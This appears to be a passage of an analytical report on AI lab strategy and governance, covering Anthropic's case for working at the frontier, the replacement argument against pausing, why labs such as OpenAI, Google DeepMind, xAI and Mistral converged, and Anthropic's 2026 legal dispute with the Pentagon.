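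The argument is stronger against a pause that covers training but not hardware. In 2023 Karnofsky warned in *We're not ready* that temporary bans on large training runs could lead to extraordinarily fast progress and a more intense international race if developers kept adding chips and improving algorithms. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* predicts that a global, well-enforced pause would reduce risk significantly if it also restricted the production of some hardware, but that a Western pause on training alone would have more ambiguous effects. Concern about spare compute is therefore a good reason to include chips in any slowdown, but it hardly justifies a lab buying more of them.

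### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons for studying the largest models. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how their methods perform as models grow, and they may need powerful models to produce convincing evidence that such models are dangerous. Anthropic adds that paying for access to another company's model would not be enough, because some research requires developing models in-house.

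Amodei made a similar point in September 2026 when he explained why he had not favoured slowing down in 2023. He wrote that studying alignment risks in the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This makes sense as a reason to study today's models, but it is awkward for Anthropic's original case, because in 2023 the company called frontier safety research vital and accepted the risk of speeding up AI to do it.

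None of these reasons requires a lab to lead. One of Anthropic's founders said in a 2022 podcast interview that the company should avoid racing ahead and could do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". Outsiders can now use models fairly close to the state of the art, since Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. In-house work still matters for studying the newest models and the training process.

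Staying close to the frontier may cost nearly as much as leading. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, argues that the company's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. It lists a shortage of compute, a botched training run and a missed breakthrough as threats to that access. By this reasoning, almost anything that makes Anthropic's models more capable also helps its safety research, so it sets no clear limit on how hard the company should compete.

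Anthropic said that if evidence showed AI safety was essentially unsolvable, it would "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. Until it had enough evidence to the contrary, it would act as though safety might be unsolvable. But it admitted that the worst case could look like the best case until someone had built very powerful AI, so the evidence might arrive too late.

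In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his defence of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy, Karnofsky thinks that a lab that paused alone while the evidence of danger was unclear would mostly seem to be crying wolf. He expects labs to spend a long time in this "grey zone", and gives chemical and biological weapons as an example. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from these weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause might someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but says this would depend on the evidence and the political situation at the time.

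### Whether Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier

Some people believed that Anthropic had promised to follow the leading labs rather than overtake them. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the model of that name, Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch".

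The pseudonymous writer Gwern described a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. As Gwern understood the plan, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only its second-best ones, and wait for a competitor to release something better first. An Anthropic employee remembered a much vaguer strategy. Before joining, the employee had understood that Anthropic would think carefully about when to release models, but had never heard that it would not advance the state of the art.

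Anthropic's published statements were also vague. In 2023 it wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. The forum post accepts that Anthropic never made a hard public commitment to stay behind.

Anthropic told investors something quite different. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that the company had predicted in fundraising documents that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The two messages don't strictly contradict each other, because a lab could try to win such a lead while keeping its best models private. But an investor who heard only one of them would have had a misleading picture of the company's plans.

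The first two versions of Claude fit the plan Gwern described. But in March 2024, Anthropic announced that Claude 3 set new industry benchmarks. Some people defended the launch by noting that Claude 3 was not far ahead of GPT-4 on most tests and did worse than a newer version of GPT-4. This defence became harder to make in June, when Anthropic said Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed its competitors' models. By 2026 Anthropic was regularly releasing some of the strongest models in the world.

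Most likely, Amodei described an intention in private and some listeners took it as a promise. This would not count as a founding commitment, because it was never public. But Anthropic may have benefited from the reassurance, and the forum post fairly criticises the company for not clarifying its position after the confusion over Claude 3.

The employee said that the Responsible Scaling Policy had since made the strategy more definite, and that Anthropic would build and release models as long as it stayed within the policy's limits. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, which removed part of what some people had accepted as a substitute for its staying behind.

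### What rivals copied

The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for Anthropic's "race to the top". OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and by early 2026 GovAI had counted eleven companies with such frameworks.

Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit for these frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish them, so some may have acted because of political pressure. ARC Evals, an outside group, had also helped design Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's example probably affected the form and timing of the frameworks more than whether they appeared at all.

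The policy seems to have improved Anthropic's own safeguards. Karnofsky credits it with making Claude much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. To do this, Anthropic had to change its production systems, respond to customers' complaints and work with the partners who offer Claude on their own platforms. An outside research group could not have learned how to do all of this. Karnofsky is unsure, however, whether the results justified the effort.

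Rivals also appear to have copied ways of relaxing the frameworks. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both added competitor clauses within about six months of Anthropic widening its own in 2024. They may also have drawn on METR, which had proposed such an exception in 2023. METR's version required a company first to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, and then to tell its employees, board and government that its own scaling was no longer safe. Google DeepMind's version was vague and had no comparable requirements.

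Anthropic has also loosened promises that were about to become hard to keep. In 2023 it promised to define the standards for each safety level before training models that reached the level below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* suggests that the company may have abandoned this promise by the time it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in 2025. The company's policy page did not highlight the change, though a marked-up document linked from the page showed it.

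Anthropic has recognised that a race to the top can reverse. Its *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposed a law requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, partly so that they could not withdraw these voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful. How other companies respond to Anthropic's 2026 rewrite should be a good test of whether this reversal happens. GovAI hoped that they would adopt Anthropic's Risk Reports but worried that they would only weaken their own promises. If they mostly weakened their promises, Anthropic would have to give up much of its claim to be improving the industry by leading it.

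### The replacement argument

A lab can also argue that stopping would achieve nothing because a more dangerous developer would take its place. Anthropic's version, quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, is that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", safety-focused labs should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to less careful developers.

*If bad guys don't pause, do you?* breaks the argument against pausing into two premises. The first is that reckless developers exist and will continue whatever the careful ones do. The second is that a careful lab can make the most advanced AI safer only if it stays ahead. The argument leaves out the possibility that the careful lab makes everyone else hurry.

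Suppose a lab has a 25% chance of being the first to build very powerful AI, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a rival builds it first. The lab's presence also adds to the overall risk by intensifying the race. Staying in the race is worthwhile only if this added risk is smaller than a quarter of the difference between 20% and the risk of catastrophe if the lab builds it first.

| Risk if this lab builds it first | Most that its presence can add to the overall risk before leaving is better |
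|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 percentage points |
| 15% | 1.25 percentage points |
| 18% | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% | 0 |

The numbers in the table are invented, and a lab that made its rivals safer would have a stronger case than the table suggests. But a lab that drops safety promises to keep competing moves to a lower row, which weakens its reason for competing.

Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers build it and is not fixed. This is plausible, and the replacement argument works only if it is true. If every lab's AI were equally dangerous, which lab came first would not affect safety.

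*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic dropped out, frontier progress would probably slow only a little, and the other American labs would still be ahead of China. Fear of authoritarian governments is therefore a much better argument against all American labs stopping than against one lab stopping.

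Anthropic's official explanation described the race as a collective action problem, which suggests that labs might slow down if they could trust one another. Karnofsky wrote that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and did not think it plausible that the rest of the industry would behave as Anthropic did. If he is right, replacement is more likely, but Anthropic's calls for labs to agree on a slower pace are less likely to succeed.

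Every lab can use the replacement argument, because each can see itself as the responsible one. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders later wanted an alternative to OpenAI. But at most one lab can be the safest, so if five labs each stay in the field because they believe the other four are more dangerous, at least four of them are mistaken. Huamani describes a September 2026 *Saturday Night Live* sketch that made fun of this by having an actor playing Amodei announce that all the major AI leaders agreed: "We do not condone what we are doing."

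People also disagree about what makes a developer worse. Amodei worries most about authoritarian governments and careless companies, while kouteiheika worries more that rich and powerful people will monopolise the technology, and objects to Anthropic's work with the American military. Someone who shares kouteiheika's priorities might prefer a less cautious developer that releases its models openly.

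Some of Anthropic's critics accept a version of the argument. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group would support resuming development only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could go without losing.

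Lifland also quotes Amodei's condition for stopping. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is consistent with the replacement argument, because a careful lab has nothing to offer if care makes no difference. But Amodei did not say what evidence would change Anthropic's belief, or who besides Anthropic would judge that such evidence had appeared. Anthropic has stopped temporarily for a more modest reason. It delayed its next training run in November 2026 after deciding that the next generation required better alignment and security than the company had at the time.

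### The break with former allies

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years working on the main stage of model training at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Amodei replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and days later called for the industry to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers had also petitioned the US government.

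Amodei and Coxon seem to agree on much of the danger but not on what a worried person should do about it. Coxon left the industry, while Amodei continued to build AI and, Lotz reported, still considered stopping "infeasible and undesirable."

By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November, some prominent people in AI safety had openly broken with it. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to show that a lab could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. Its commercial success is beyond dispute, but the critics were questioning whether it was building AI carefully, and the spokesperson offered no new evidence that it was.

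On the day of the listing, protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. A ban would also apply to Anthropic's rivals, so it would largely avoid the problem of rivals replacing a lab that held back, at least in countries that enforced it. Less than two weeks later, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He and the protesters agreed more about the rules for all labs than about what Anthropic should do before those rules existed.

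## Why labs founded on different plans came to behave alike

Each new lab's founders promised something the existing labs did not offer. OpenAI was meant to be a nonprofit alternative to Google, and Anthropic a more careful alternative to OpenAI. Elon Musk presented xAI, which he founded in 2023, as a third option beside Google and OpenAI. Yet all four labs now sell a chatbot, charge businesses to use their models and have sought Pentagon contracts.

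Three former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris the same year with a promise of openness. They planned to publish the weights of its models so that anyone could run them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding form | Nonprofit | Public benefit corporation | Ordinary startup | Benefit corporation | Ordinary company |
| Present form | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Listed public benefit corporation with a trust | Part of Google, a listed company | Part of SpaceX, a listed company | Ordinary company |
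| Main funders | Donors, then Microsoft and SoftBank | Amazon, Google and public investors | Google | Musk, venture capital and Gulf investors | Venture capital and the chip-equipment maker ASML |
| Products | ChatGPT and paid access to models | Claude and paid access to models | Gemini and paid access to models | Grok and paid access to models | A chatbot and paid access to models |
| Openness of models | Best models closed, some weights public | Closed | Best models closed, some weights public | Newest models closed, some older weights public | Many weights public, some models closed |
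| Military work | Accepted "any lawful use" by the Pentagon | Worked for the Pentagon but refused two uses | Accepted "any lawful use" | Accepted "any lawful use" | Supplies the French armed forces |

The labs sell similar products and differ most in legal form. Even Mistral became more like its rivals for a while. In February 2024, five months after publishing its first model, it offered its best model only as a paid service and announced a partnership with Microsoft. But it published the weights of a later flagship, Mistral Large 3, in December 2025.

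### What the AI Now study found

In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, published Maroussia Lévesque's study of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lévesque compares each company's legal structure and stated mission with its conduct. The three structures differ, and OpenAI's has changed over time, so if structure matters, conduct should vary with it.

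The study concludes that all three companies favour money when it conflicts with their mission. In *Coming Soon*, a notice announcing the study, Lévesque (2026) put the finding more cautiously, writing that "corporate structure alone does not force AI companies to walk the walk". Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the mission further, but also to give critics new tools, such as shareholder activism and securities disclosure rules.

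The cautious version is easier to defend because three companies are too few to show that structure makes no difference. Suppose a special legal form cuts the chance that a lab chooses money in a serious conflict from 95% to 75%. There would still be a 56% chance (0.75 × 0.75) that OpenAI and Anthropic would both choose money, so seeing both do it would tell us little about whether the form helped.

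The companies also differ in age, size, leadership and customers, which makes it hard to credit or blame any one feature. All three reached the frontier, so the comparison leaves out any lab that kept its promises and fell behind.

### Three routes to similarity

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in a new field often start out quite different but grow alike as the field matures, even when this does not make them more efficient. They described three ways this happens, which often overlap in practice.

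The first is pressure from those an organisation depends on, as OpenAI depended on Microsoft's investment. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* describes OpenAI as a Microsoft "satellite" from 2019, because Microsoft's money bought privileged access to OpenAI's models and a chance to steer its work. The term exaggerates Microsoft's control, but OpenAI did begin supplying commercial technology soon after it came to rely on a commercial backer.

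On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. A lab that wanted the work had to accept the same provision as its rivals, whatever its founders had promised.

Organisations also imitate others when they are unsure what works. In May 2025, when Altman announced that OpenAI's business would become a public benefit corporation, he called this "the standard for-profit structure for other AGI labs" and named Anthropic and xAI. He apparently did not know that xAI had given up that status a year earlier. Imitation helps explain why OpenAI chose this form, but its investors' demands better explain why it restructured at all.

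Finally, people with similar training carry the same professional norms from one employer to the next. Several researchers who had studied at OpenAI how language models improve with more compute later co-founded Anthropic, which also pursued better models by adding compute. Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral, had worked on DeepMind's 2022 study of how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Founders therefore shared an expensive method for building better models, even when they disagreed about openness or safety.

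Shared norms can also spread caution. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic in 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain Anthropic's business with the Pentagon.

### Labs that fell behind or disappeared

Labs at the frontier could look alike even if no lab ever changed, because those that refuse to commercialise rarely reach it. DiMaggio and Powell treated this kind of competitive selection as separate from the three processes they described.

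EleutherAI, a volunteer group that formed in 2020, set out to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3 with donated computing. The largest language model it trained had 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. By 2023 it had become a nonprofit institute and shifted its attention to studying models. The Allen Institute for AI, another nonprofit, has published the weights, data and training code of its OLMo models. Researchers value these releases, but the models are much less capable than the leading ones.

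Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 for a friendly chatbot called Pi but struggled to make money from it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its 70 employees, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection's public purpose did not keep its staff from leaving for an ordinary company.

Safe Superintelligence, the lab that planned to release no products before superintelligence, is a partial exception because it found investors without selling anything. But Meta reportedly tried to buy it in 2025 and then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. That November, Ilya Sutskever, who had taken over from Gross, said the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change, partly because he had come to see value in letting the public encounter powerful AI gradually. OpenAI makes a similar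 argument for iterative deployment.

Selection better explains why no large nonprofit is at the frontier than why labs broke their promises. OpenAI, Google and xAI were each growing when they changed their commitments, and none was about to fail.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In its 2018 AI Principles, Google ruled out some applications of AI, including weapons and some surveillance. But it also wrote that it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue, and would be willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

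The pledge initially affected Google's business. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked government certifications for some of the work. In December 2022 Google won a share of the replacement contract, worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

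Google was still unusual at that point among large AI developers in having a public list of this kind, but the others soon moved further towards military work. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic announced a partnership with the data company Palantir to supply Claude to them.

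Google removed its list on 4 February 2025. In a post the same day, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". The new principles call for human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but do not rule out weapons.

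Hassabis was one of the DeepMind founders who obtained the pledge against military use in 2014. In 2025 he told TIME that people could no longer assume democratic values would win. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's progress in AI had given him real reasons to reconsider. Still, a company can believe that democracies need strong armed forces without dropping every limit on weapons or surveillance. Google could have replaced its ban with a narrower one, as Anthropic did.

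The cost of compute explains little here. Google did not need outside investors, and the Pentagon contract it won in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, was less than 0.1% of its parent company's annual revenue. Larger cloud contracts may have mattered more. But the most likely explanation is that the government wanted AI suppliers, Google's leaders had become more willing to help, and its rivals' decisions had made the pledge look like an unusual sacrifice. The staff who had won the pledge in 2018 could also no longer protect it.

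### xAI's public-benefit status

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to have a material positive impact on society and the environment. In a law article on the governance of AI startups, Fan and Nguyen attribute this structure to concern about AI safety. Also in March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

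According to state records that CNBC reported in August 2025, xAI had ended its status as a benefit corporation by 9 May 2024. Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was still before the court at that point. Less than three weeks later, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion.

The timing suggests that xAI may have been simplifying its structure for investors. But no public document shows that investors asked for the change, and Anthropic raised billions of dollars while keeping the equivalent status. Musk controlled xAI and may have decided that the extra duty was not worth having.

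That duty had been weak because the public had no right to enforce it. After xAI gave it up, it ran gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis before it had air permits for them, and nearby residents complained of pollution. xAI said the turbines were temporary and did not need permits. Keeping the old status might not have changed the decision, but it would have given any shareholder who objected a stronger argument.

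xAI changed its legal purpose in 14 months without announcing it, while OpenAI spent more than a year negotiating its restructuring with two attorneys general. OpenAI had a charity's assets to protect, so public officials could intervene. xAI had only shareholders. Musk merged it with his social network, X, in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired the combined business in February 2026. By June, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* was describing SpaceX itself as an AI rival of Anthropic.

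### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the clearest remaining difference between the labs, but the company accepted military work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would attack without human control.

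In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Neither limit dates from Anthropic's founding, but the company told a court that giving them up "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

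On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or it might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

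Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. Anthropic responded that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, rivals then accepted the terms Anthropic had rejected.

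Altman said OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reflected the company's own principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards that OpenAI and the Pentagon had described as "safety theater". The two labs professed similar limits, but Anthropic was willing to lose the contract over the wording.

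Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues reasonably in the Pentagon's favour that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Claude in unrelated work, especially as Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it.

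### What the refusal cost

The contract at the centre of the dispute was worth up to $200 million over two years, little more than two days of Anthropic's average revenue in the first half of 2026. The greater danger was that contractors and other customers would leave. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

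The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that Anthropic expected hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone to be at risk. Its executives thought it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and several billion dollars in total. They made these estimates while asking a court for urgent help, so they had reason to emphasise the danger. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, meanwhile assured customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected.

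A court blocked most of the government's measures within a month, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing very quickly. But the Pentagon did move away from Claude. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the department said it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. In October, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could harm its reputation however the litigation ended, and could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection, as Nolan reported.

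Anthropic also benefited. Booth noted that Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, ahead of ChatGPT. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that defence officials suspected Amodei was partly addressing his own employees and engineers at rival companies. Even if they were right, he may have been sincere. A lab depends on researchers as well as customers, and researchers who care about limits on weapons can push it to act differently from its rivals.

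### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March 2026 because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the supply chain law.

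Part of her evidence was that negotiations had continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". She thought the record plausibly supported the view that the government would have quietly made a deal after punishing the company in public.

The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. During the argument in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI models could justify treating them as a risk (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress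 any limits on his authority" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

The rulings concern different laws, so one designation still stands even though Anthropic defeated the other. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

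### What has converged

The evidence for convergence is strongest in the labs' business model. The labs build large general models, sell access to people, companies and governments, and spend much of the money on compute for the next model. They raise capital in different ways, but all need a great deal of it.

The labs' legal structures have not converged as their behavior has. OpenAI moved from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, while xAI gave up its benefit corporation status and became part of an ordinary company. Anthropic kept its original form and added a trust.

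The labs' conduct has converged only partly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted similar competitor clauses in their safety frameworks. But OpenAI put advertisements in ChatGPT, while Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep them out of Claude. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models and Mistral publishes the weights of many, while Anthropic keeps its own closed. These differences matter to users and researchers, even though the companies compete for many of the same customers.

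The law scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg think structure helps explain the remaining differences between labs. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), they compare the OpenAI Foundation to the foundations that control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, which run competitive businesses and use some of the profits for charity. OpenAI can present a Pentagon contract as income for good causes, such as the $25 billion its foundation has committed to health and AI resilience. Anthropic has no charitable parent to fund, so it has to justify the contract as part of developing AI safely.

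This may make refusal easier for Anthropic to defend, but there is no public evidence that its trust or its legal purpose caused the refusal. Anthropic published its conditional pause policy on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Within three days, the same leaders, under the same legal structure, had loosened one commitment and accepted a serious risk to their business to keep another.
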